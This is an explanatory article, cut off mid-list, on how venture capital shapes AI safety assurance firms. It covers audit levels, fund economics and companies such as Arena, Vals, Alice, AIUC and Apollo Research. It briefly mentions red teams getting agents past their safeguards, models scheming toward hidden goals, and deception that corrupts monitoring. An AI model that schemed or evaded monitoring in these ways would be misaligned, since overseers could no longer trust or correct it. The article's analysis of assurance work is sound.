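# How Venture Funding Shapes AI Safety Assurance Firms

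## AI safety assurance and venture funding explained

In AI safety assurance, an outside party gives others grounds to trust a claim about an AI system or its developer. This party, called the assessor here, may test the system, inspect the developer's records, issue a certificate or sell an insurance policy. The term "assurance" came to AI from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the data against a benchmark, and communicating the result to people who could not have checked for themselves.

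Venture capital is money from a fund with a fixed life that buys shares in young companies and relies on a few very large gains. Many of the newer AI safety assessors have raised it. An assessor is useful only as long as it will report bad news, while venture investors need the companies they invest in to grow very fast and then be sold at a high price. Whether these two needs conflict depends on what an assessor can honestly conclude, who pays for the conclusion, and what a fund must earn before it closes.

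### What each kind of assurance can establish

Suppose a company sells an AI agent called Porter that answers hotel guests' messages. Porter can look up bookings, change them, and refund up to $500 without human approval. It runs on a large model that the company licenses from a big AI developer. A hotel chain is thinking of buying Porter but worries that it might give one guest another guest's details, or that a stranger might persuade it to issue refunds that aren't owed.

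An evaluation measures some property of a system. To evaluate Porter, an assessor might send it 520 messages that ask, in various disguises, for another guest's details, and count the leaks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out how much a result of no leaks proves. If Porter leaks on a fraction p of such messages, the chance of no leaks in n messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it leaks half as often, the chance is (1 − p/2)ⁿ. Dividing the first number by the second gives the factor by which a result of no leaks should reduce the odds that Porter has the higher leak rate. With p at 1 in 100 and n at 520, the factor is 0.07, so a hotel chain that started at even odds should now put the chance of the higher rate at about 7 percent. With p at 1 in 1,000, the factor is 0.77, and the chance falls only from 50 percent to about 44.

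The rarer the harm, the more messages it takes to produce the same strength of evidence. By Kaur's formula, a tenfold shift in the odds takes 458 clean messages at a rate of one in a hundred, roughly 4,600 at one in a thousand and some 460,000 at one in a hundred thousand. Even these figures assume that the messages are independent and resemble what real guests send.

In red teaming, people or other AI systems act as attackers who change tactics as the attack goes on. If a red team gets Porter to refund $500 to a stranger, and can do it again, it has proved that the failure is possible, however many other tests came back clean. A failed attempt is harder to interpret. Kaur shows that if the team's method would succeed nine times in ten against an unsafe agent and one time in ten against a safe one, a single failed attempt is about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean messages at the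 one-in-a-thousand rate. If the method breaks safe and unsafe agents equally often, a failed attempt is no evidence of safety. Few buyers of a red-team report will know how well the method distinguishes safe agents from unsafe ones.

In an audit the assessor examines the company as well as the product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by several dozen researchers for outside scrutiny of the leading developers, define an audit as a systematic examination of an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims, which gives assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. Porter's auditor would read the release records, interview engineers, rerun a sample of the company's own tests, and check that the version in the test reports is the version that guests talk to. The auditor could then conclude that the company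 does run its leak tests before each release. (Usage varies. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), "audit" covers only the examination of the technology, and "assurance" takes in the company's processes too.)

An audit can be correct about everything it covers and still mislead. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, the auditor examines the best-behaved version of Porter, while a big customer uses another with looser refund limits. An audit's scope therefore deserves as much attention as its verdict. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did.

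Certification reduces an examination to a yes or no that a buyer can use without reading the evidence. *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, published by DSIT, the British science and technology ministry, defines it as an independent body attesting that a product, organisation or person has met objective standards. A certificate covers only what the standard requires, so if the standard has no requirement on refunds, Porter can be certified and still give money to strangers. Where no standard exists, the UK government's guide describes what the client is getting as "advice, not assurance". SOC 2, the document that business customers most often ask software companies for, is similar to certification in that an accounting firm reports on a service company's security controls. It doesn't cover the risks specific to AI agents, so Porter's maker could have a SOC 2 report that found no problems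 and an agent that any guest can fool.

An insurer gives its judgment of an AI system as a price or a refusal to quote one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers base prices partly on test scores and the audits a customer has passed, since AI changes too fast for past claims to be much of a guide. One advantage of insurance over other kinds of assurance is that an insurer that misjudges Porter loses its own money. But a premium reflects only losses that somebody will claim, so a leak that a guest never learns about costs the insurer nothing. Insurers also do little of this pricing yet. According to the same paper, most of their exposure to AI agents comes from older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Trout works for a firm that sells AI insurance, and several of his co-authors work for insurers or brokers, which is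 a reason for caution about their market forecasts, though less so about their admission that the industry is unprepared.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Porter inherits any flaws in the model it is built on, and its maker cannot look inside that model. This is why Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model that company builds on. Their proposal concerns developers of "frontier" systems, meaning general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. It sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor has seen and how much the auditor has taken on trust. The cost figures are loose estimates.

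| Level | Duration | What auditors see | What they can catch | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Abilities that need skilled prompting; any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
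| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside the model; samples of training and test logs; safety documents; staff in several departments | Negligence; selective use of favorable test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, logs, decisions and relevant staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
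| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that no expert has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Audits change most at AAL-3, where the auditor starts looking for lies as well as mistakes and carelessness. At lower levels, the auditor assumes that the company is not lying. Brundage and colleagues also attach financial conditions to the levels. At AAL-1, an auditor need only disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, it should also draw its revenue from a range of clients. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. They regard AAL-4 as a possible tool for checking an AI agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

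Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a floor for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. They call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. Among its first examples, they count a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of the developer Anthropic's report on the risk that its own models would commit sabotage. In December 2025 most evaluators fell short of AAL-1 because they had no more access to a model than an ordinary user.

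Several things keep assurance at that low level. Developers decide who gets inside access, and they grant it voluntarily under confidential contracts written anew each time. Assessors usually test a model once and do not retest it when the developer changes it. Methods for showing trade secrets to outsiders without risking theft are immature. Staff are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI, mostly in nonprofits and government institutes. They expected AAL-2 to become practicable by mid-2026 if companies and assessors invested in it, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 in 2027 at the earliest.

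In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* still described safety claims about AI as resting entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies had chosen. That seems a fair description of the commercial market, but "entirely" goes too far because British and American government institutes also test models before release.

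### Who pays the assessor, and who owns it

Several parties could pay for Porter's examination. The simplest choice is Porter's maker, which wants a certificate to show hotels. Under this arrangement, called auditee-pays, the company that stands to gain from a good report also chooses who writes it. Hotel chains could pay instead. They want accurate findings about Porter, but each would prefer that a rival buy the report and share it. An insurer also has a direct interest in accurate findings, at least about losses it would have to cover. Trout and colleagues describe a precedent in which insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing body, in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. Governments can pay from taxes and have the authority to demand access, though Brundage and colleagues doubt that most of them can hire and keep enough specialists. Donors can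 pay for work that no customer would buy, but only while they stay interested.

Assessors of frontier AI currently rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. Alternatives such as an industry-wide levy are a matter of rules and oversight. Even an assessor who takes no fee still needs the developer to grant access to the next model, and Brundage and colleagues see this as an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might end the relationship.

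Calling an evaluator "third-party" can hide who is paying for the evaluation. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, reserves the term for independent evaluators and calls a contracted evaluator a "second party". By that usage, much of what companies advertise as third-party assurance is second-party. The accord on AI that the White House released on September 29, 2026 asks developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the gap she points to is real, because two developers could keep the same promise with reports of very different value.

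Who owns an assessor is a separate question from who pays it. Imagine two assessors that each charge Porter's maker $50,000 for a certificate. A group of accountants owns one and shares out the profit every year. Venture funds own 40 percent of the other and hold two of its five board seats. Both firms have the same incentive to please Porter's maker, because it pays them the same fee. But the accountants could live well for thirty years on a firm that never grows, while the funds need theirs to grow. A nonprofit with no shareholders may still depend on one developer's contract for half its budget.

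As a rough rule, whoever pays for an assessment has the most influence over its verdict, while the assessor's owners have the most influence over what sort of firm it becomes, including which clients it seeks, what it charges, whether it hires experts or programmers, and when it is up for sale. The rule breaks down when an investor owns part of both the assessor and the company whose AI it is assessing, because this portfolio conflict gives the investor a stake in the verdict.

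### How a venture fund works

A venture fund is a partnership between limited partners, who supply nearly all of the money, and general partners, who manage the fund, pick the companies and sit on their boards, often on several at a time. The University of Washington's teaching slides, *Structure of “Traditional” VC Partnerships*, list state pension funds, funds that invest in other funds, and wealthy individuals among the limited partners. Limited partners commit to a sum, which the general partners call in by installments, most of it during an investment period of three to five years, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025).

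A fund also has a limited life, usually ten years, with one or two more if the limited partners consent, according to Coding VC's blog post *Behind the Scenes at a VC Fund, Part 3*. By the end, the general partners have to turn the fund's holdings into cash through exits, in which another company buys the firm or the firm lists its shares on a stock exchange. A firm that the fund backs in its third year therefore has about seven years, or nine at most, to become attractive to a buyer or to stock market investors.

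The managers' own pay depends on these exits. Coding VC gives the standard terms as a yearly fee of 2 percent of the fund plus 20 percent of the profits (carried interest), while the Washington slides put the fee at 2.5 to 3 percent. Litvak's *Venture Capital Limited Partnership Agreements* (2009), a study of hand-collected contracts, finds that the rules on when managers receive their share often work as an interest-free loan from the limited partners. The date of a sale can therefore matter to managers as well as its price.

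The fund gets shares in return for its money. Suppose it puts $10 million into an assessor and receives 2.4 million of the firm's 12 million shares. It then owns 20 percent of the firm, which implies that the whole firm is worth $50 million. The assessor later raises money twice more, each time issuing 2 million new shares to new investors. The fund still has 2.4 million shares, but the total is now 16 million, so its stake has fallen to 15 percent, a reduction called dilution. A fund can limit dilution by buying some of the new shares, and managers usually set money aside for this. The fund will normally have asked for a board seat too, which gives its manager a vote on budgets, the choice of chief executive and any offer to buy the firm.

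Suppose the fund has $200 million and its managers aim to return three times that, or $600 million. For the fund's 15 percent stake in the assessor to produce that return alone, the whole firm must sell for $4 billion ($600 million ÷ 0.15). If the limited partners expect their threefold return after the managers have taken 20 percent of the profits, the stake must bring in $700 million, which raises the firm's sale price to nearly $4.7 billion.

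Other investments will usually contribute something. Fees of 2 percent a year over ten years use up $40 million, which leaves $160 million for sixteen investments of $10 million. If eight of them fail, five return the money invested and two return three times as much, those fifteen bring in $110 million. The sixteenth, the assessor, must supply the other $490 million, which at a 15 percent holding still requires a sale at about $3.3 billion. A fund that aimed only to return its investors' money would need the assessor to sell for about $1.3 billion if nothing else paid off.

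These figures explain a good deal of behavior that can look like greed from outside. If someone offered $500 million for the assessor, a founder who still owned a fifth of it would receive $100 million. The fund would receive $75 million, which is seven and a half times what it put in but less than two-fifths of the $200 million that the limited partners committed. The founder and the fund manager can therefore disagree in good faith about the offer. Fund managers also cannot know which of the sixteen firms will be the large success, so they have reason to push all of them to try. To go from $50 million to $4 billion in seven years, a firm has to grow in value by about 87 percent every year.

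Growth equity comes later in a firm's life. The investor puts in a larger sum, perhaps $100 million for a tenth of a firm that already has revenue, to pay for more sales staff or expansion abroad. Fewer of these investments fail, so the investor can accept a smaller multiple on each. An investor who buys into an assessor at a $1 billion valuation will be disappointed by any sale below that price, and will probably have negotiated some say over whether such a sale happens.

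### Expert hours and software subscriptions

Whether an assessor can ever be worth $4 billion depends heavily on what it sells. Hartwell and Tickbox are two hypothetical assessors, each with $40 million of revenue a year (all the figures are invented, and real prices move with the stock market). Hartwell sells the time of experts, who spend weeks with each client. It pays them $26 million, spends $8 million on everything else, and keeps $6 million. Tickbox sells a subscription to software that collects evidence from a client's computers and fills in most of the report. It spends $8 million on hosting and customer support and $18 million on programmers and sales staff, and keeps $14 million.

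If a buyer pays 15 times annual profit for either firm, Hartwell is worth $90 million, or $2.25 per dollar of revenue, and Tickbox is worth $210 million, or $5.25 per dollar of revenue. The gap comes entirely from the difference in profit.

Growth widens the gap between Hartwell and Tickbox. To double its revenue, Hartwell must find, train and pay twice as many experts, so its profit at best doubles, to $12 million. Tickbox can double its revenue by spending another $8 million on hosting and support and perhaps 50% more on programmers and sales staff, which raises its profit from $14 million to $37 million. Its customers also keep paying until they cancel, whereas Hartwell has to win each engagement separately. A buyer who expects such growth will pay a higher multiple of today's profit. At twenty-five times profit, Tickbox sells for $8.75 per dollar of revenue, almost four times as much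 as Hartwell.

To reach the $4 billion sale, Hartwell would need revenue of nearly $1.8 billion a year. If all of it came from AAL-1 audits at $450,000, the middle of the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate, Hartwell would have to do some 3,900 audits a year. At $300,000 of revenue per expert, it would need about 5,900 experts, and the field currently has a few hundred. Tickbox would need revenue of about $460 million, or roughly 18,000 customers paying $25,000 each. There are far fewer frontier developers than that, but there may well be 18,000 companies like Porter's maker.

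## Today's assurance firms and how they earn money

Arena, which runs a website that ranks AI models by popular vote, had the highest disclosed valuation in late 2026 among firms whose main business is assessing AI. Its investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October. It issues no certificates and does little safety testing. Most organizations that look for dangerous abilities in the most advanced models are far smaller, and several rely on donations. Other companies attack AI systems for a fee to find their weaknesses, and one sells certificates that come with insurance.

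### Ranking models

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors to its website type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Constantin (2026) reports more than 10 million of these comparisons in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. The researchers formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., in April 2025, according to Contrary Research. That September, the company began charging AI developers and other businesses for detailed analysis of how its users judge their models.

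Arena's customers pay by use. According to Sacra, another research firm that covers private companies, the bill depends on how many contests, votes and prompts an evaluation uses. Arena's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was about $30 million in December 2025 and had reached $100 million by June 2026. Its chief executive concedes that this income is not recurring like a subscription. A developer that has finished testing one model can stop paying until it has another, so the projection could turn out too high in a year with few releases. Arena also pays other companies for the answers its free users read, a cost that Tickbox, the hypothetical software firm, does not have.

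Start-ups raise money in rounds, beginning with a seed round, then Series A, Series B and so on. Arena raised $150 million in its Series A in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion. The venture firm Felicis and UC Investments, the University of California's investment arm, led the round, according to *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, which the company published under its earlier name, LMArena. In October, Arena raised a $200 million Series B at a valuation of $3.1 billion, led by the venture firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

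At a valuation of $3.1 billion, investors were paying about $31 for each dollar of Arena's annual revenue, while a buyer of fast-growing Tickbox paid $8.75, so Arena's investors must expect it to become much bigger. For the October investors to triple their money, Arena would have to be worth $9.3 billion, or more if it issues further shares. At Tickbox's price per dollar of revenue, Arena would need sales of about $1.1 billion a year to be worth $9.3 billion, over ten times the June figure.

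Arena mostly measures which answers people prefer. A user comparing two replies about a tax return can't judge from them whether either model would help someone attack a power station. Alongside its October funding round, Arena released an Alignment Index that tries to measure how AI departs from human values in everyday use. This is closer to measuring safety, but Arena's reputation and revenue still depend on users' votes, and researchers have questioned how evenly its ranking treats different developers.

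Vals AI also ranks models, but with tests instead of votes. It works with lawyers, bankers and other specialists to turn real tasks into benchmarks, keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, and scores the results automatically. On October 6, 2026, its main index ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 68.9 percent at $15.68 per test, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 67.0 percent at $21.34. A law firm choosing a model can use those numbers directly. Vals has also started to measure what it calls frontier risk. Its *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* lists cybersecurity, mental health and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI's ability to speed up the development of better AI.

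Vals raised $40 million in August at a valuation of $400 million, according to *Series A*, the founder's own announcement (Krishnan, 2026). Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large general venture firm, led the round. Sacra's *Vals AI* also reports a $5 million seed round from April 2024, which brings the total to $45 million. Krishnan reports revenue eight times that of all of 2025 but doesn't give the 2025 figure, so the business could still be small.

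Vals seems to earn most of its income from businesses that use AI models rather than from the companies that make them. According to Sacra's *Vals AI Benchmark Fragmentation Risk*, it sells private test suites, live scoring and links to its customers' software tools, while its free public rankings persuade businesses that its tests are worth buying.

Vals has working relationships with firms that gain from a good score on its indexes, though these firms may not pay it anything. Four companies that sell web search for AI systems (Exa, Keenable, Parallel and Tavily) are partners in its index comparing web search tools. Vals also built its self-improvement index with CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers.

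Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Investing in Vals*, explain why a16z invested in the company. They argue that every market in which sellers know more than buyers ends up with an independent scorekeeper, citing Moody's and S&P in credit and UL in product safety. They also praise Vals for producing results within hours of getting access to a model. They call benchmarks perishable, giving the example of a finance test that Vals replaced in May because it no longer separated good models from better ones. Running a benchmark costs little, but each new one takes expert time, so some of Vals's costs resemble those of Hartwell, the hypothetical firm of experts.

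### Red teaming for developers and businesses

Alice, an Israeli company formerly known as ActiveFence, spent eight years cataloguing harmful online material and now uses that archive to test AI models. Before a developer releases a model, Alice's researchers try to get past its safeguards with malicious prompts and simulated tasks. *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* (Dina, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google and Cohere among Alice's clients. Alice also sells to businesses that use the finished models. These customers set their own rules on top of the developer's safeguards, then run simulated attacks to look for data leaks and breaches of those rules.

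In August 2026 Alice raised $140 million, as much as it had raised in total before then. Apax Digital Funds, a growth equity investor, led the round and will take a board seat. Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told Bloomberg that the valuation was close to $1 billion, while the Israeli press put it at $700 million to $800 million. If these figures include the new money, the new investors hold between a seventh and a fifth of the company. To double their money, they would need the company to sell for between $1.4 billion and $2 billion.

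Schwartz would not tell Bloomberg which models Alice had tested, citing confidentiality. Such secrecy is normal in security work because a published list of weaknesses helps attackers, but it limits how far red teaming can count as assurance. If Porter's maker hires a red team and keeps the report to itself, Porter may well become safer, but the hotel chain learns nothing from the report. Much of what investors are paying for in this part of the market is advice to the client.

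Gray Swan, an American competitor, raised $40 million in May 2026 from the venture firms Wing and Madrona, the trading firm Hudson River Trading, the investment arms of Snowflake and Samsung, and others. The company says every major frontier developer uses its platform. Haize Labs, which automates stress tests of language models, reportedly raised money at a valuation of about $100 million in an earlier round. These details come from New Market Pitch's *AI Safety* (2026), an investor guide from a market research seller. Irregular, which specializes in testing how well frontier models can carry out or assist cyberattacks, announced $80 million in funding in September 2025, led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures.

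New Market Pitch concludes that investors like red teaming when it is software that a client can run repeatedly, and find it less exciting as manual consulting. The firm sells pitch material, so it has reason to make a category sound exciting, but its judgment agrees with the comparison of Hartwell and Tickbox. This preference favors automated attacks, which can run after every change to an AI system. Hiring an expert that often would be too expensive, but an expert may think of something that the software doesn't try.

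### Security products for businesses

A larger group of companies sells tools that help businesses control the AI systems they use. Geordie AI, a London company whose founders include veterans of the cybersecurity firm Darktrace, makes a platform for securing and governing AI agents. The venture firm Balderton Capital led Geordie's $30 million round in May 2026, less than a year after the company's $6.5 million seed round. Fortune (2026) calculated from British company filings that the deal valued Geordie at about $180 million.

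According to New Market Pitch, WitnessAI, which sells a similar product, raised $58 million in January 2026. Arcade.dev, which controls what an agent may do, raised $60 million in June. Braintrust raised $80 million and Fiddler AI raised $30 million. Both help companies test their AI systems and monitor them in use.

These companies find it easier to win customers than auditors do, because they don't have to persuade them that outside assurance is worth having. The head of security at a large company already has a budget, already buys software to stop attacks, and can treat AI as one more thing to protect. Big security vendors have also been buying these companies, which gives investors a plausible exit within the life of a fund.

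Most of these firms sell safeguards rather than assessments. A hotel chain that installs such a product to monitor Porter gets no outside opinion on whether Porter's maker told the truth. The products may well prevent more harm than many certificates do. But growth in this group is weak evidence that anyone is building the capacity to audit AI developers, even though investors' guides list both safeguards and audits under AI safety.

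### A certificate with insurance attached

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) writes a standard for AI agents, certifies agents against it, and arranges insurance for those that pass. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of Anthropic. AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with a $15 million seed round (Fortune, 2025). NFDG, the fund of the technology investor Nat Friedman, led the round, and the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann also invested. Preqin's investment database entry, *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, puts the valuation at $57.4 million, so the seed investors received about a quarter of the firm. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that the firm had raised a further $40 million by September 2026. That figure is less certain than the seed figure because it comes from a consultant's blog post about a podcast interview with Kvist.

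AIUC's customers are companies like Porter's maker. In February 2026 it issued a policy to ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices. The policy covers data leaks and financial losses caused by an agent making something up. In August, Lovable, whose software lets people build apps by describing them, obtained a certificate under the AIUC-1 standard. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reports that businesses using Lovable's agent now have insurance through Lloyd's of London against the failures the standard aims to prevent. Stan describes the certificate as aimed at purchasing departments, which must approve software before a company can use it.

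An insurer has reason to judge carefully because it pays claims when it is wrong, but AIUC may not pay most of the claims that result from its mistakes. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes traditional insurers as backing the policy, with AIUC working through them. If those insurers pay most of the claims, AIUC mainly risks losing their goodwill and future business when it issues a bad certificate. That could still be a strong incentive for a young firm that depends on a few partners, though it is weaker than paying the claims itself.

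AIUC is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This legal status protects directors who reject a profitable but harmful plan. It does not change who owns the shares or elects the board, so a venture fund can invest in a PBC on much the same terms as any other company.

AIUC is also connected to the proposal for AI Assurance Levels. Two of the paper's several dozen authors, Cristian Trout and AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani, work there. The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that argues for wider auditing. AIUC has given money to AVERI and would profit if auditing became more common. Brundage told Fortune's AI editor that AIUC values auditing as a way of checking compliance with the standards it writes. These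 ties don't make the proposal wrong, and its authors also include people from universities and nonprofit evaluators.

### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research tests frontier models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. It opened in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to a new project. In January 2026 it announced its conversion from a nonprofit into a public benefit corporation and a seed round led by the venture firm 50Y, with money from Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and several others (Apollo Research, 2026). It did not state the amount.

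Apollo said it formed a company mainly because demand for its tests was growing and it expected to struggle to meet that demand as a nonprofit. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm. The independent valuation matters because donors paid for the research and the new shareholders stand to profit from it. Donors will continue to pay for Apollo's governance work and part of its research.

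Apollo has reserved some board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts about AI. He holds one of the board's three seats, and a second mission director will join if the board grows to six. Mission directors would therefore have between a fifth and a third of the votes on a board of three to six. They can argue, object in the minutes and resign in public, but they can't block a sale that the other directors want unless Apollo's other rules give them a veto.

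Apollo Research now has two businesses that would grow in different ways. The first is testing AI models. In a series of posts in September and October 2026, Apollo argued that outside testers need to work inside an AI developer with the same access as an employee, since tests of the finished model come too late to catch problems that arise earlier. Such testing is slow and needs scarce specialists, as at Hartwell. The second business is Watcher, a program that monitors AI coding agents and warns of dangerous behavior, and it could grow as Tickbox does. The seed money is for Watcher. If Watcher sells well, Apollo's investors will have financial reasons to want the next dozen hires there, and the board will have to decide how many evaluators to hire instead.

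### Assessors without venture money

METR, which reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, is a nonprofit funded by donations and takes no payment from AI developers for its evaluations. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, builds open tools for examining how AI systems behave. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, works to prevent pandemics and tests whether models can give expert help with dangerous viruses. None of the three has shareholders who expect a sale or public listing, but all need donors and access to models.

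AVERI studies how audits of frontier AI should work and argues for policies that would encourage them, but it does not conduct audits. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports that it had raised $7.5 million toward a target of $13 million, enough to cover 14 staff for two years. Besides AIUC, its donors include the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, the nonprofits Halcyon Futures and Fathom, and some employees of frontier AI companies. Brundage expects accounting and testing firms, or new start-ups, to do the audits.

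AVERI's budget target works out at about $460,000 per person per year, including overheads. If the few hundred people who evaluate frontier AI full-time number 300, and each costs as much as an AVERI employee, the nonprofit and state side of the field spends roughly $140 million a year. Alice raised that much in one round, and Arena raised more in each of its two 2026 rounds. The estimate could easily be off by half in either direction, since a think tank doesn't pay for the computing power that evaluators use, and civil servants earn less than American researchers.

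This comparison overstates the advantage of venture-backed firms, because a nonprofit's budget covers one year, while a venture round covers perhaps two or three and much of it goes to sales staff and advertising. Even if Arena spread its $200 million over three years, it would have about $67 million a year from that round alone, ten times what AVERI hopes to spend.

### Who the investors are

General venture firms have put in the largest sums. a16z owns part of both ranking companies, having led the Vals round and backed Arena since 2025. Writing for the firm in *Investing in LMArena*, Midha (2025) argued that no business would stake its future on AI systems that only their creators had evaluated. a16z also holds shares in Mistral and Thinking Machines, two developers whose models Vals ranks, which is a portfolio conflict in the strict sense. There is no sign that either has benefited. Mistral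 ranked fourteenth and Thinking Machines sixteenth among the 17 developers on the Vals index in early October.

Specialist funds are much smaller. Juniper Ventures, in San Francisco, invests only in AI assurance and started its first fund in 2024. Apollo was one of the first three investments of its second fund. A small fund can do well from a modest sale. A $20 million fund that owns a tenth of an assessor gets all its money back if the firm sells for $200 million, whereas a $200 million fund with the same stake needs a $2 billion sale. A founder who wants to build a careful firm of moderate size therefore has reason to prefer a small fund's money, although that fund may not be able to pay for the next round.

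DNV, a Norwegian certifier that has long inspected ships and industrial equipment, put $2.5 million into Juniper's second fund. DNV describes the investment as part of a wider plan to invest in AI assurance. For a certifier, a small stake is a cheap way to learn which methods work and which firms it might later want as partners. DNV's business also depends on its reputation as a certifier, so it would lose more than a general investor if AI assurance became discredited.

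Technology and security companies have invested too. The cybersecurity company SentinelOne and Samsung Electronics took part in Alice's August round, according to press reports, though Alice's announcement mentions neither. Dina points out that SentinelOne now owns part of a firm that sells to the same customers. The investment arms of Salesforce and Dell have backed Arena, and Samsung's investment arms have also backed Gray Swan and WitnessAI. These investors may care less about the sale price than about early access to the technology, a closer relationship or the chance to buy the firm. This can make them more patient than a venture fund, but they are also the investors most likely to have a product that the firm might one day have to assess.

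Finally, some of the money comes from people and companies in frontier AI. Ben Mann owns part of both Anthropic and AIUC. AIUC certifies the makers of agents, so he has no direct portfolio conflict unless it starts to assess Anthropic, but a certificate for an agent that runs on Anthropic's models would help Anthropic a little. Anthropic also invested in Goodfire, which builds tools for looking inside AI models. Developers and their staff understand the technical problem better than most investors, which is a reason to welcome their money, but they are also the people the strictest audits would investigate.

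### How much goes to testing frontier models

| Organization | Main work | Who pays for it | Money raised | Main investors or donors | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Ranks models by users' votes | AI developers and other businesses | $350 million in 2026 | Felicis, UC Investments, Lightspeed, Khosla, a16z | For-profit |
| Vals AI | Ranks models on professional tasks | Mainly businesses that use AI | $45 million in total | a16z, 8VC, Bloomberg Beta | For-profit |
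| Alice | Attacks models before release and business systems afterward | AI developers and other businesses | $280 million in total | Apax Digital; SentinelOne and Samsung reported | For-profit |
| Gray Swan | Automated attacks on models and agents | Mainly AI developers | $40 million in 2026 | Wing, Madrona, Snowflake, Samsung | For-profit |
| Geordie AI | Security and control of agents | Businesses that use agents | $36.5 million in total | Balderton, General Catalyst | For-profit |
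| AIUC | Certifies agents and arranges insurance | Makers of agents | $15 million, plus a reported $40 million | NFDG, Emergence, Terrain | PBC |
| Apollo Research | Tests frontier models for scheming; sells monitoring software | AI developers, software customers and donors | Seed round of undisclosed size | 50Y, Juniper | PBC |
| METR | Tests frontier models for dangerous abilities | Donors | Donations only | Philanthropic donors | Nonprofit |
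| AVERI | Researches and promotes audits | Donors | $7.5 million by January 2026 | Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures, Fathom, AIUC | Nonprofit |

The 2026 funding rounds in this section with known sizes total about $870 million. Ranking firms raised $390 million of that, or 45 percent, and companies that sell businesses tools to secure and monitor their AI raised about $260 million, or 30 percent. Alice and Gray Swan, the two red-teaming firms, raised $180 million, and AIUC raised a reported $40 million. The total leaves out many smaller firms, and a single large round can shift the shares considerably.

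Even so, it limits how much can have gone to testing frontier models for danger. If all the money Alice and Gray Swan raised went to that work, its share would be about a fifth of the total. If half of Alice's money goes to serving its business customers, the share falls to about an eighth. Including Arena's Alignment Index, the risk benchmarks at Vals and Apollo's seed round would raise the share, but probably not by much.

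The small size of the market for frontier audits explains much of this. Suppose all 17 developers on the Vals index, some of them too far behind the leaders to count as frontier, each bought two AAL-1 audits a year at $450,000 apiece and one AAL-2 audit at $1 million. They would spend about $32 million a year. An expert firm that won every one of those contracts would be worth about $73 million at Hartwell's price of $2.25 per dollar of revenue. If each developer moved up to AAL-3 at $5 million a year, spending would reach $85 million and the firm would be worth about $190 million. A $200 million venture fund that owned 15 percent of the firm would receive less than $30 million from its sale.

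## The case that growth investment weakens assurance

A venture fund that can't earn its return from auditing frontier developers may stay out of assurance altogether, or it may back assessors that sell something quicker to far more customers. Critics of growth investment worry about the assessors that go for volume. No single author makes the whole case. Its parts come from investors, market analysts, legal scholars and critics of the AI industry, and some of them would reject the conclusion. Put together, it runs as follows:

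1. Investors need the assessor to grow fast.
2. Fast growth takes many clients at a low cost per client.
3. Most clients want a credential, and they want it quickly.
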